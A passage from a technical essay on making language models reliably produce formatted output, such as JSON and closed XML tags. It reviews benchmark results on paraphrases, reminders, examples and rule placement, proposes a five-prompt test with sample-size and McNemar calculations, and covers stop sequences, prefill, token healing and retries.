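|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Return only a valid JSON object" | Yes | 98.6% | 94.7% | 38.2% | 97.1% |
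| Paraphrase 1: "Output only JSON" | No | 31.2% | 14.8% | 28.9% | 96.0% |
| Paraphrase 2: "A single valid JSON object" | Yes | 97.9% | 27.8% | 88.6% | 97.5% |
| Paraphrase 3: "The output is only JSON" | No | 30.9% | 96.0% | 14.1% | 96.8% |

Random sampling doesn't explain Qwen's drop. Across three runs of the original prompt, 98.4 percent of the news items got valid JSON either every time or never. The model could also still do the task, since the category it chose under each paraphrase matched its choice under the original about 95 percent of the time.

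Qwen failed with paraphrases 1 and 3, the only two that never call `trigger_terms` a list. They say only that the field must contain three substrings. In the example of a failure that Maiti and Chowdhury print, the phrases are present but the square brackets around them are missing: `"trigger_terms": "Ryder Cup", "US", "golf"`. Maiti and Chowdhury describe the paraphrases as preserving the instructions, but these two left out a detail that Qwen seems to have needed.

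This doesn't explain all the results. Llama did badly with paraphrase 2, which mentions a list, and well with paraphrase 3, which doesn't. Mistral and four other models produced extractable JSON in at least 84 percent of replies under every wording. Replies were also limited to 150 tokens, so a long preamble could have left too little room for the JSON object. The safest lesson is to describe the form of each part of the output and to test a new wording on the model that will use it.

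A related benchmark suggests that rewording a prompt harms compliance less than adding instructions does. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFEval++, which adds nine related prompts to each of the 541 in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark of checkable instructions. Three of the nine reword the original, three add a compatible instruction, and three either change a detail, such as a word limit, or set the same format rule in a different task. A model passes only if it follows the checked instructions in every prompt of a group.

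| Prompts that must all pass | GPT-5 | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.9% | 92.1% | 58.0% |
| Original and three rewordings | 90.4% | 88.9% | 41.4% |
| Original and three with an added instruction | 86.5% | 80.0% | 33.3% |
| Original and three with a changed detail or task | 88.7% | 80.6% | 34.2% |
| All ten | 78.4% | 71.0% | 22.2% |

Part of GPT-5's fall from 95.9 to 78.4 percent comes from requiring success on all ten prompts. If each prompt had a 95.9 percent chance of success and the chances were independent, all ten would succeed only 66 percent of the time. GPT-5 did better than that because its failures clustered on the same tasks. The fall therefore doesn't prove that the slightly changed prompts were harder than the originals.

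The rows with four prompts can be compared more fairly with each other. All three models did best on rewordings and worst when the prompt contained an added instruction. The scoring did not cover the added instruction, so adding it seems to have made the original rules harder to follow.

### Reminders, capitals and bans

LangChain, a widely used library for building applications on language models, includes the reminder "Remember to always open and close all the tags" in *XML_FORMAT_INSTRUCTIONS*, its standard prompt for XML output. After the reminder, the prompt gives one correct example and two incorrect ones, the first of which has an unclosed inner tag. This shows that developers use such reminders, but not that the reminders work. A developer who finds that the prompt helps can't tell whether the reminder or the examples were responsible.

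A reminder might reduce early stopping by making the closing tag more likely than the end-of-turn token. Why it would prevent a nesting error is less obvious. A model that fails to track which tags are open may already encode the rule correctly, and repeating the rule doesn't add information about which tags are open. Both explanations are plausible mechanisms rather than measured effects.

The four prompts in the news test happen to differ in how often they repeat the instruction to reply with only JSON. The original includes it three times, once under the output format and twice under the heading "Important", while each paraphrase includes it twice. The third statement made no visible difference. Mistral returned JSON with nothing around it in 15.2 percent of replies to the original and 15.1 to 15.4 percent of replies to the paraphrases. For Hermes-3, another of the eight models, the rate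 was between 13.8 and 14.0 percent for all four prompts.

But these strict scores are hard to interpret. For seven of the eight models, the best of the four scores was between 12.6 and 15.4 percent, and the eighth, Falcon3, scored zero on all four. Such similar results for models from different makers suggest a shared cause in the test's setup or its checker. If something else was adding text to most replies, no reminder could have shown much effect.

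It is also unclear whether capitals and threats affect compliance, because Amit Verma's emphatic prompt combined them with other changes. A proper test would change only one feature, for instance by giving a model the same emails once with "Close the tag" and once with "CLOSE THE TAG".

A common piece of advice is to tell a model what to do instead of what not to do. FIREBENCH seems to offer a test of this, because it requires certain content in one copy of 200 writing and programming prompts and forbids certain content in another. Of the 11 models, five scored higher on the requirements, five scored higher on the bans, and GPT-4.1 scored 94.5 percent on both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed 79.0 percent of the requirements and 74.5 percent of the bans, while Llama 4 Maverick followed 80.5 and 91.5 percent, respectively.

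However, the requirements and the bans were different rules, not two wordings of the same rule. In one printed example, the requirement was to label a database query "Final SQL:", and the ban was on code fences and comments. The scores show that models can often obey bans, but not whether "Reply only with the tag" works better than "Don't write anything outside the tag".

Explicitly banning code fences seemed to work for Gemma 2-9B but not for Claude Haiku 4.5, so it is worth trying when a fence breaks the parser. Banning conversational openers requires more caution when the payload is long, because the ban may also shorten the content.

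The prompt can also ask the model to write an end marker or answer a further request after the closing tag. This changes what the model has to write next, so it needs its own tests.

### Showing an example

An example can show details that a description leaves out. A complete example object in the prompt for the news items would have included the square brackets around `trigger_terms`, which might have made the word "list" unnecessary for Qwen.

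*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports results for Mistral-7B, an older small model. The model had to state its confidence in an answer as a decimal between 0 and 1, and the table shows how often a program could read that number. The task in one dataset is to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and the task in the other is to identify how two sentences are logically related.

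| Version of the prompt | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| Instructions in a different order | 94.2% | 34.6% |
| Three examples | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| Implicit framing | 98.8% | 100% |

With three examples in the prompt, about 94 percent of outputs were readable on both datasets, while the reordered prompt worked well on one and badly on the other. This fits with examples making a format more stable, but a version without examples did even better, and the versions also differed in other ways. The results also come from one small model's confidence scores, so they are weak evidence for a rule about tags.

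Including an example in the prompt doesn't guarantee the right format either. FIREBENCH prints a prompt for the altered box format that includes a short example, `\boxed[A]`. If all the prompts for that format had one, GPT-4.1 failed in 47 percent of cases despite being shown the correct delimiter.

Examples also carry risks. A model might copy the example's date when an email has none, or treat a code fence around the example as part of the requested format. LangChain's prompt, for instance, puts the list of tags inside a fence. The studies above don't measure either risk, but both are easy to avoid by using a recognisable date that is unlikely to occur in the emails and putting the example on its own line without a fence.

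### Placing the rule

A format rule in a chat prompt can go in the system prompt, a message with standing instructions that comes before the conversation, or in the user's message. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, compared the two placements by asking five models for a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five of the rules never changed. They set the first word, the closing sentence, the number of paragraphs and the length range, and banned exclamation marks. Each of the other rules required or banned a particular word.

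The table shows how often an essay followed every rule. The last column shows how much the share of individual rules followed changed when Eliav moved 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | Effect of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | No clear difference |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | −8.7 points |
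| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | +6.6 points |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | +5.1 points |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | −1.8 points |

The move helped two models and hurt two, so no single placement of the rules is best for every model. The smallest effect, 1.8 points, is also doubtful. Each model wrote only 80 essays per placement at 160 rules, so a difference that small can look statistically significant only if every rule in every essay counts as a separate observation. Rules within one essay aren't independent, because a single bad reply can break many of them.

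These effects provide little evidence about a single pair of tags. At 160 rules, the five structural ones make up only 3 percent, so the last column mostly measures whether the models used or avoided particular words. The required first word and closing sentence are the nearest equivalents to an opening and a closing tag, but the placement figures combine them with the other rules.

The number of rules had a much larger effect than their position. Sonnet 5 scored 93.8 percent with 10 rules and 23.8 percent with 40. If each rule's chance of success had stayed the same and the chances had been independent, the score with 40 rules would have been about 77 percent, so the model followed individual rules less reliably as the list grew. Bibra, Kumar and colleagues also varied the number of formatting constraints in *Joint Evaluation of Compliance, Planning, and Consistency under Paraphrase* and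 found average compliance of only 0.46 to 0.56 for GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek.

The layout of the rules mattered a lot for one model. Eliav wrote the same rules as a Markdown list, plain lines, continuous prose and a table. At 40 rules, Gemini Flash followed 18.1 percentage points fewer of them in prose than in plain lines, while the other four models changed by less than one point. Gemini Flash's replies often contained no essay, only the end of what looked like a hidden check of the rules. A long set of rules in an awkward layout can therefore lead to leaked reasoning that breaks a parser. No layout was best for every model, and Qwen 35B did slightly better with plain lines than with Markdown.

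Eliav's experiment doesn't show whether a rule should come before or after a long email within the same message, because both versions gave the rules before the essay task. Putting the rule last might help because it would be closer to the reply. The reordered prompt for Mistral-7B suggests that order can matter, but its results ranged from 34.6 to 94.2 percent across datasets. A developer can test both positions by moving the rule without changing its wording.

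### A prompt rewritten

In this invented prompt, the request for the deadline comes with an unusual delimiter, several unrelated style rules and a lot of emphasis. `{email}` stands for the message text.

```text
IMPORTANT!!! Read this email and give me the deadline in the
proper format, i.e. <<deadline: ... :deadline>>. Be professional,
concise and friendly. DO NOT add any other text and NEVER forget
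to close it, or your answer will be REJECTED!!!

{email}
```

A plainer version could read:

```text
Find the deadline in the email below.

Reply with one opening tag, the deadline as a month and a day, and
one closing tag, like this:

<deadline>February 29th</deadline>

If the email gives no deadline, write "none" between the tags. If it
gives several and doesn't make clear which one counts, write "unclear".

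{email}
```

Nobody has tested this rewrite as a whole. It changes many things at once, so comparing the two prompts would show whether the changes helped overall but not which ones mattered. The table gives the support for each change.

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An ordinary pair of tags replaces the unusual delimiter | Moderate. Zhang, Bei and colleagues and Masciari and colleagues found lower compliance with unfamiliar formats, but neither tested a made-up tag name. |
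| The prompt describes each part of the reply | Suggestive. In Maiti and Chowdhury's test, Qwen failed with the two prompts that didn't mention a list. |
| The style rules are gone | Moderate. Dong and colleagues found that added instructions lowered compliance, and Eliav found the same with much longer lists. The effect of three short rules may be small. |
| The prompt shows a complete reply | Weak. Three examples went with stable results for Mistral-7B in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, but a version without examples did better. |
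| The example uses an unlikely date | Untested. It should make copying easier to spot. |
| "None" and "unclear" are permitted answers | Untested here. They let the model report a missing or ambiguous deadline without breaking the format. |
| A description of the whole reply replaces the ban on other text | Untested. The bans and requirements in FIREBENCH were different rules. |
| The capitals and the threat are gone | Untested. Verma's emphatic prompt changed several things at once. |
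| The reminder to close the delimiter is gone | Untested. If closing tags still go missing, it is worth adding back as a separate trial. |
| The rule stays in the user's message, before the email | Not a change. Eliav found that the better placement depends on the model. |

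## Testing end markers and requests placed after the closing tag

If the model still omits closing tags with a plain prompt, a developer can ask it to write something after the tag. This can be an *end marker*, which is a fixed string such as `DONE`, or the answer to a *trailing request*, which is a small extra question, unrelated to the main task, that the model has to answer after `</deadline>`.

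End markers and requests placed after the closing tag are both meant to prevent early stops, on the assumption that a model ends its turn when the reply looks complete. If the prompt also asks for the capital of Kenya, stopping after `August 15th` would leave that question unanswered, so the end-of-turn token should become less likely. Cheng and colleagues got empty replies from base models after a closing code fence, which gives the assumption some indirect support.

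However, the model sometimes omits the closing tag even though the prompt asks for it, and `DONE` carries no more information than the tag, so the model might omit both. A question still requires an answer, so if the idea is right, a trailing request should work better than an end marker.

An improvement could also have other causes. The added sentence may mention the closing tag again, lengthen the prompt, or state the format rule closer to the reply.

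No published experiment appears to have compared how often models close a tag with and without an end marker or an unrelated trailing request, although papers, forums and code repositories contain plenty of markers, complaints and advice. The five-prompt test described below is therefore a proposal, and its predictions are untested.

### Markers and reminders in use

End markers are common in practice. The prompt in *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026), a study of conversation, requests a JSON object and then requires the output to end with `<END>`. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed 17 agent frameworks, which run a model in a loop until a task is done. In 13 of them, the loop stops based on something the model generates. One framework, CAMEL, checks for the text `CAMEL_TASK_DONE`. These markers are meant to signal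 to a program that the work is finished, not to protect a closing tag.

Forum users suggest similar tricks but don't count failures. One suggestion in *Issue with OpenAI API Ignoring Prompt Instructions to Exclude Specific HTML Tags* is to have the model end an article by stating that it followed the rules about tags. A user in *Codex models often miss closing tags?* pastes a reminder about closing tags into new coding prompts. In *Markdown and XML Closing Tag Issues*, RandomGuy stopped using tags altogether after finding that Gemini 2.0 Flash began omitting closing tags at around 40,000 to 50,000 tokens.

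An end marker wouldn't help with every such complaint. In *Structured output*, a user describes Gemini models that wrote 20 records correctly and then changed the name in a closing tag on the 21st. The models did write a closing tag, so making them less likely to stop before it wouldn't correct the name.

The most detailed report is *Getting cut-off responses with Mixtral 8x7B*, a Hugging Face post about an older open-weight model. The developer wanted three tagged sections from an invented pathology report and told the model several times in the prompt not to stop before closing the outer tag. One reply still ended inside the second section, at `January 1, 197`. Fixing missing spaces in the chat template had already removed most of these stops, and telling the model not to end a reply in the middle of a birth date helped somewhat with the rest.

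In this case, the model ended its turn with half of one section and all of another unwritten. This is a single report about an old model with a known template fault, but it shows that unfinished work doesn't always prevent an early stop.

### Two nearby experiments

Wang, Wang and Wu also told nine models to end their final reply in scripted scheduling and customer-support tasks with the marker `<sig>done</sig>`. The models did so in 99.0 percent of final replies, and in 99.7 percent with a reminder at the end of the prompt. There was no tagged payload before the marker, so the test can't show whether a marker makes a model close an earlier tag.

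The 99.0 percent figure may also indicate how rarely replies stop before a closing tag. The marker is a tagged span at the very end of a reply, where an early stop would cut off `</sig>`. If the checker required the complete marker, early stops at that point affected at most about 1 percent of replies. The figure rests on only 36 final replies per model, but it suggests that a test of closing tags may have to detect a rare fault.

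The same researchers tried a harder rule that required the model to end every reply based on a tool result with a tag naming the current stage of the task. When they replaced the stage with the fixed word `active`, compliance fell by 12 to 22 percentage points on four of seven models, so a fixed marker isn't always easier to produce. A meaningless fixed string, `qzx`, produced about the same compliance as `active`, which suggests that the choice between `DONE` and another string matters little.

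A reminder had mixed effects on compliance with this rule. At the two points in each task where the model could have called a tool, missing tags fell from 25.4 to 16.6 percent of replies, but malformed tags rose from 10.7 to 14.4 percent. Fully correct replies rose only from 11.4 to 14.0 percent. Counting only missing tags would have made the reminder look much more effective than it was.

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) comes closest to testing a trailing request. Mittal took 90 prompts from Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, each with a writing task and a format rule, and appended a second task, introduced by the words "Additionally, please also complete the following". The table shows how often three models still followed the format rule.

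| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |

The extra work lowered compliance, and rules about the end of the reply were among the worst affected. With one arithmetic problem added, DeepSeek's compliance with a rule to end on a given phrase fell by 50 points, though Mittal used only six prompts for each kind of rule.

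Part of that fall may come from the prompts, which didn't say which part of the reply had to come last. A model could write the required phrase at the end of its essay and then solve the problem, which would fail the check even though the phrase is there. A trailing request for tagged output should therefore state the order.

Mittal also tried a version with the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and a reminder at the end, and compliance rose to between 90 and 100 percent. Mittal credits the reminder, but this version also dropped the original writing task, leaving only the format rule and the added task. The models had less to do, which could explain some of the recovery.

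### Five prompts for the same emails

To tell the explanations apart, a developer could test each email with five versions of the deadline prompt. All five contain the same description of the tagged reply, and any added text goes between that description and the email.

| Prompt | Added text |
|---|---|
| Plain | None |
| Reminder | "Remember to write the closing tag `</deadline>`." |
| End marker | "After the closing tag `</deadline>`, write DONE." |
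| Trailing request | "Also name the capital of Kenya. Write the tagged deadline first and the capital second." |
| Leading request | "Also name the capital of Kenya. Write the capital first and the tagged deadline second." |

The extra question is short, has one right answer that a program can check, and has nothing to do with dates, so its answer is easy to tell apart from the payload. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of missing closing tags, compared with the plain prompt:

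| Explanation | Reminder | End marker | Trailing request | Leading request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something remains to be written after the tag | No change | Fewer | Fewer | No change |
| The prompt mentions the closing tag again | Fewer | Fewer | No change | No change |
| The prompt is longer | Small change | Small change | Larger change | Same as trailing request |

The trailing and leading requests give the cleanest comparison because they use the same words in a different order. Neither prompt length nor an extra mention of the closing tag can explain a difference between them. If the trailing request produces fewer missing tags, having something left to write after the tag probably helps. The leading request should also be compared with the plain prompt, because a line of text before the tag might itself cause missing tags and make the trailing request look better than it is.

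The end marker and the reminder both mention `</deadline>` once, in sentences of similar length, but only the marker gives the model something to write after the tag. If they work equally well, a developer may as well use the reminder, which adds nothing to the reply. Comparing the marker with the trailing request would show whether having any text to write after the tag is enough to get the model to close it, or if that text has to be an answer.

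All the additions are in the same place, so differences between them can't be due to their distance from the reply. Distance could still explain why the reminder or the marker does better than the plain prompt, since both put a mention of the tag slightly nearer the end. Testing this would require a sixth prompt, with the reminder after the email.

The reminder and the end marker shouldn't affect preambles much, since neither changes what comes first. The trailing request may add some if the model answers the short question before the long one. The leading request always puts "Nairobi" before the opening tag, so only additional text should count as a preamble. Nothing should follow the closing tag with the reminder, while `DONE` should follow it with the end marker and "Nairobi" with the trailing request. The end marker might also make closing remarks such as "Let me know if you need more"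 rarer, but this is a guess.

### How many replies does the test need?

Suppose the plain prompt loses the closing tag in a proportion $p_1$ of replies and the new prompt in a proportion $p_2$. With separate emails for each prompt, the number of replies needed per prompt is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

This is a special case of a formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent *power*, meaning it would detect a true difference of this size in 80 of 100 repeated experiments. Detecting a fall from 5 to 2 percent requires about 585 replies per prompt.

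| Fall in the failure rate | Replies per prompt |
|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 196 |
| 5% to 2% | 585 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,670 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 |

The last row uses roughly the rate of unclosed fences that Lee and Kang found in everyday documents. At that rate, the experiment is hardly worth running, and a developer would do better to retry the occasional broken reply.

Testing only emails that have already failed makes the fault more common in the test, but the old failures can't serve as the baseline. Some of them happened by chance, so the same emails will fail less often the next time, whatever the prompt. The plain prompt therefore has to be run again on the selected emails, along with the other prompts.

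Lowering the temperature isn't a good way to reduce the noise either. Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under study, and a temperature of zero would hide the occasional early stops that the test is meant to detect. Some newer models (the GPT-5.6 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8) also rejected a temperature setting in Verma's study.

With an open-weight model, the one-step test of the end-of-turn token's probability avoids most of the sampling. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) measured this probability at every position of a model's outputs. In outputs that reached the length limit, it never rose above 0.001. Estimating a probability that low by sampling would take thousands of replies. Miller notes that using probabilities instead of sampled answers removes all the sampling noise, leaving only the variation between emails.

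### Pairing the replies

Sending the same emails with every prompt allows a paired comparison. Suppose 500 emails produce these results, with one reply per email and prompt:

| | New prompt closes the tag | New prompt doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompt closes the tag** | 466 | 9 |
| **Plain prompt doesn't** | 24 | 1 |

The failure rates are 5 percent for the plain prompt and 2 percent for the new one. *McNemar's test*, which Lee and Kang chose for comparing conditions within a model, ignores the 467 emails with the same result under both prompts and looks at the other 33. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 33 would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like a coin toss. The exact test calculates how often 33 tosses would come out at least as unevenly as 24 to 9:

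$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{33}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{33} \approx 0.014$$

If the prompts made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in about 1.4 percent of experiments. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that includes this test. For 25 or more disagreements, the library switches to an approximation, which gives 1.5 percent here.

### Several replies to each email

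A developer with too few emails can draw several replies to each one. Five replies to one email are not five independent observations, though, because some emails are harder than others. The usual remedy is to average the failures within each email and then compare the averages. With $N$ emails and $K$ replies to each under both prompts, Miller gives the variance of the measured difference as

$$\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/K}{N}$$

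Here $\omega^2$ measures how much the true effect of the new prompt varies from email to email, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the average sampling noise under each prompt. Extra replies reduce the sampling noise but not $\omega^2$.

Suppose, for example, that nine in ten emails never cause a failure. The tenth fails half the time under the plain prompt and a fifth of the time under the new one. The overall rates are again 5 and 2 percent, but the numbers needed for 80 percent power change:

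| Replies per email | Emails needed | Replies per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 428 | 428 |
| 5 | 142 | 711 |
| 20 | 89 | 1,770 |

With one reply per email, testing both prompts on the same emails cuts the number of emails needed from 585 to 428, because emails that fail under one prompt tend to fail under the other. Repeated replies can make up for a shortage of emails, but the fewer emails there are, the more replies are needed in total, and below about 71 emails no number of repeats is enough. Adding new emails, where they are available, is therefore more efficient than repeating replies.

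Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that collecting repeated answers often helps considerably when comparing models. On a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. Pairing the problems and averaging over repeated answers reduced this to 2 to 4 points. Repeats help most when sampling noise is larger than the variation between questions, as it usually was.

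Emails can also be related. If 50 come from the same company newsletter, they belong in one group, and the analysis should resample whole groups instead of single emails. Ignoring this can make a result look far too precise. For one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

### Ten possible comparisons

Five prompts allow ten pairwise comparisons. Even if all five had the same effect on format compliance, testing each pair at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive far more than 5 percent of the time.

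*Holm's method* corrects for this. With $m$ comparisons, it sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. A p-value of 0.014 passes if it is the smallest of three (limit 0.0167), but fails if it is the smallest of four (limit 0.0125) or of all ten (limit 0.005).

The correction has to cover every comparison the developer made, including those left out of the write-up. Chandrahas applied it to a published ranking of nine models, which implies 36 comparisons, and three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant.

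A developer should therefore choose a few comparisons before collecting data. Three would cover the main questions here: the trailing request against the leading request, the end marker against the reminder, and the plain prompt against the reminder. Planning for the strictest of the three limits raises the unpaired sample from 585 to about 780 replies per prompt, or 3,900 for the whole test.

### Running the prompts side by side

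The test should run all five prompts on each email, in random order, before moving to the next email. If a provider updates the model partway through, the change then affects all five prompts about equally. Verma could not tell which of his prompts worked better, partly because he ran the new ones after the baseline.

The model's version should also stay fixed where possible. A dated name refers to one version, while an alias can point to a newer model the next day. In Verma's study, six of the nine models returned only an alias. Wang, Wang and Wu had a related problem when a usage limit changed the model that played the customer after 8 of 114 tasks. They reported only the remaining 106.

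A simple safeguard is to run the plain prompt twice and compare the results as if they came from two different prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model. If the two plain runs differ clearly, the setup or the analysis is at fault, and the other comparisons can't be trusted either.

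### Side effects to measure

Every reply with an end marker fails a strict rule against text outside the tags. The test therefore needs one check for the closing tag, used for all five prompts, and another for the text each prompt requires around it. In production, the program has to remove the extra text, and the provider charges for its tokens.

A more serious risk is that the model skips the closing tag and goes straight to the extra answer:

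```text
<deadline>August 15th
Nairobi
```

The earlier calculation assumed that after the date, the model would either close the tag or end the turn. With a trailing request, it might also answer that request without closing the tag. Suppose the request lowers the chance of ending the turn from 3 to 1 percent, but in another 2 percent of replies the model writes "Nairobi" and leaves the tag open. Early stops fall by two thirds, but just as many tags are missing. The errors may also be more harmful, because a lenient parser that reads to the end of the text would return "Nairobi" as part of the deadline.

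The program also needs a rule for replies that have complete tags but no `DONE`. Wang, Wang and Wu compared two agent setups, one that used markers to decide when to stop and one that stopped when the model made no tool call. The marker-based setup's task completion rate was 13.0 percentage points lower, and 22.7 percent of its runs ended because a marker was missing. The instructions also differed, so the markers may not account for the whole gap. For a single deadline, a complete pair of tags is enough, and rejecting the reply over a missing marker would create a new kind of failure.

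In a longer conversation, a model may add the marker where it doesn't belong. When a user said thanks after a finished task, the nine models repeated their stage tag in 63 to 100 percent of replies, although the rule no longer required one.

Finally, the extra request could make the main answer worse. Mittal found that adding a format rule lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 6 to 10 points, and a second question might interfere with the first in a similar way. The developer should compare the accuracy of the dates with and without the extra request and decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. If 95 percent of dates are correct under both prompts, 780 unpaired replies to each give a margin of error of about 2.2 points on the difference, which would rule out a loss of 3 points but not 1.

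## Securing the format without relying on wording

A better prompt can make format failures less common, but it can't eliminate them, and confirming a small improvement may take thousands of replies. A developer can also change the program that reads the reply or the way the model generates it. These changes range from adding a few lines of code to controlling every token the model generates.

### A tolerant parser

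A parser that ignores text outside the tags handles preambles, code fences and closing remarks without extra tokens. It can't supply missing content, and it may extract the wrong version when a reply contains drafts.

For some models, a fallback parser is almost enough. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2-9B solve arithmetic word problems and return its reasoning and answer as JSON. They counted JSON in a code fence as a failure, and the model scored 0 percent. Enforcing a schema during generation raised the score to 86.7 percent. In a similar test by Galeone and colleagues, the same model reached 88.4 percent with only a fallback parser. The prompts differed, but the parser seems to have worked about as well as enforcing a schema.

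The program should still check the content after removing a fence, because about half of the fenced replies in Verma's study had another fault inside.

### A stop sequence

If the developer sets `</deadline>` as a stop sequence, the server ends the reply at that string and usually removes it. The program therefore receives the same text whether or not the model closed the tag:

| What the model does | Text that the program receives | Stop reason |
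|---|---|---|
| Writes the date and the closing tag | `<deadline>August 15th` | Stop sequence |
| Writes the date and ends its turn | `<deadline>August 15th` | End of turn |
| Reaches the token limit during the date | `<deadline>August 1` | Token limit |

In the first two cases, everything after the opening tag is the payload, so the missing closing tag does no harm. The stop sequence also prevents closing remarks. Preambles can still occur, and replies can still hit the token limit.

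The drawback is that the text no longer shows whether the model finished the payload. Suppose an email contains five deadlines and the model ends its turn after listing three. The program receives a list of three, just as it would if the model had closed the tag after the third. Only the stop reason distinguishes the two cases. A stop sequence means the model wrote the closing tag, while an end of turn means it may have abandoned the list. Models do sometimes abandon a span, as the Mixtral model did when it ended its turn at `January 1, 197`.

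This function reads a single deadline and uses Anthropic's names for the stop reasons:

```python
def read_deadline(text, stop_reason):
    log(text, stop_reason)
    if stop_reason not in ("stop_sequence", "end_turn"):
        return None   # token limit, refusal or another problem
    before, tag, payload = text.rpartition("<deadline>")
    if not tag:
        return None   # no opening tag
    payload = payload.strip()
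    return payload if is_valid(payload) else None
```

`is_valid` is the content check, which accepts a month and day, "none", or "unclear". For a list, the function should accept only `stop_sequence` and treat an end of turn as a failure.

Stop sequences also cause new failures because the reply ends at the first match. If the model drafts an answer in tags and then corrects it, the reply ends after the draft. A preamble such as `I'll put the date in <deadline></deadline> tags:` ends the reply before the date appears. With nested tags, only the outermost closing tag can serve as the stop sequence, so the model can still omit the inner ones.

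A shorter stop sequence, `</`, would also handle a closing tag with the wrong name, such as `</date>`. It works only if the payload never contains a closing tag.

### Prefill

With prefill, the developer starts the model's reply with `<deadline>`, so the model can't write a preamble or a fence before the tag. If the developer also sets a stop sequence, everything the model generates is the payload. Cappelletti and colleagues found in a multiple-choice test that prefill can have a strong effect.

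Prefill doesn't correct wrong answers or prevent the token limit from cutting off the output. It also removes the space a model without hidden reasoning could use to work through a hard question, and it may lead to a guess instead of a clarifying question.

Many developers can no longer use prefill. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards don't support it, according to *Append Trailing User Message*, from the documentation of Agno, a library for building agents. Anthropic's *Migration guide* confirms that the restriction carried over from Claude Opus 5 to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For the latest models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that a prefilled request returns an error and recommends instructions in the system prompt instead. The only Claude models that still support prefill are the 4.5 generation and older ones. Anyone who runs an open-weight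 model can also use it, since they control the text that the model continues.

### When a prefill ends in the middle of a token

A badly chosen prefill can distort the text that follows. In *Prompt Boundaries and Token Healing*, Lundberg and Ribeiro give an example with StableLM, a small base model. They prompted it with `The link is <a href="http:`, and it wrote a space before the two slashes, which made the address invalid. When they removed the colon from the prompt, the model wrote a valid address.

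The cause is how the tokenizer divides text. In StableLM's training data, `://` was a single token, so a separate colon token was almost never followed by two slashes. A prompt that ends with the colon forces that separate token, which makes the model less likely to produce the slashes.

Formally, the problem can arise when

$$\text{enc}(\text{prefill}) + \text{enc}(\text{continuation}) \neq \text{enc}(\text{prefill} + \text{continuation})$$

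where enc is the tokenizer and the plus sign joins two pieces of text or two lists of tokens. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, illustrate this with a small Llama model and the text "natural language processin". The obvious next letter is "g", but the model gave it a probability of only 0.002, because "processing" is normally one token.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of ending a prompt inside a token by asking models to repeat a text and supplying the start of the repetition. For computer code, Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 88.5 percent of cases when the supplied part ended at a token boundary, but only 5.1 percent when it ended inside a token. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and Xu and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer splits text.

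Ordinary chats mostly avoid the problem because special tokens separate the prompt from the reply. A prefill can bring it back by placing the boundary in ordinary text. JSON is likely to be affected, since tokenizers often merge punctuation marks. In another of Lundberg and Ribeiro's examples, the text contained a quoted string in square brackets and ended with a second opening bracket. StableLM left out the quotation mark that should have followed, because an opening bracket and a quotation mark normally form one token. A prefill of `[` for a JSON list could have the same effect. Nobody in these studies tested a prefill of `<deadline>`, so its effect is unknown.

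*Token healing* is a partial fix in which software removes the last token of the supplied text and has the model generate a replacement that must start with the removed characters. This raised Qwen3-32B's score on code to 94.1 percent. ByteSampler, an exact method that considers every way of dividing the text into tokens, reached 100 percent with about one extra model step per prompt. Without such software, a developer can tokenize the prefill together with a typical payload and check that a token boundary falls where the prefill ends. Ending the prefill with a space is a common mistake.

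### Retrying with the error message

A retry works well for occasional failures. If each attempt has an independent 3 percent chance of failing, one retry lowers the failure rate to 0.09 percent and raises the average number of calls per email to 1.03. Retrying doesn't help if the same 3 percent of emails fail every time.

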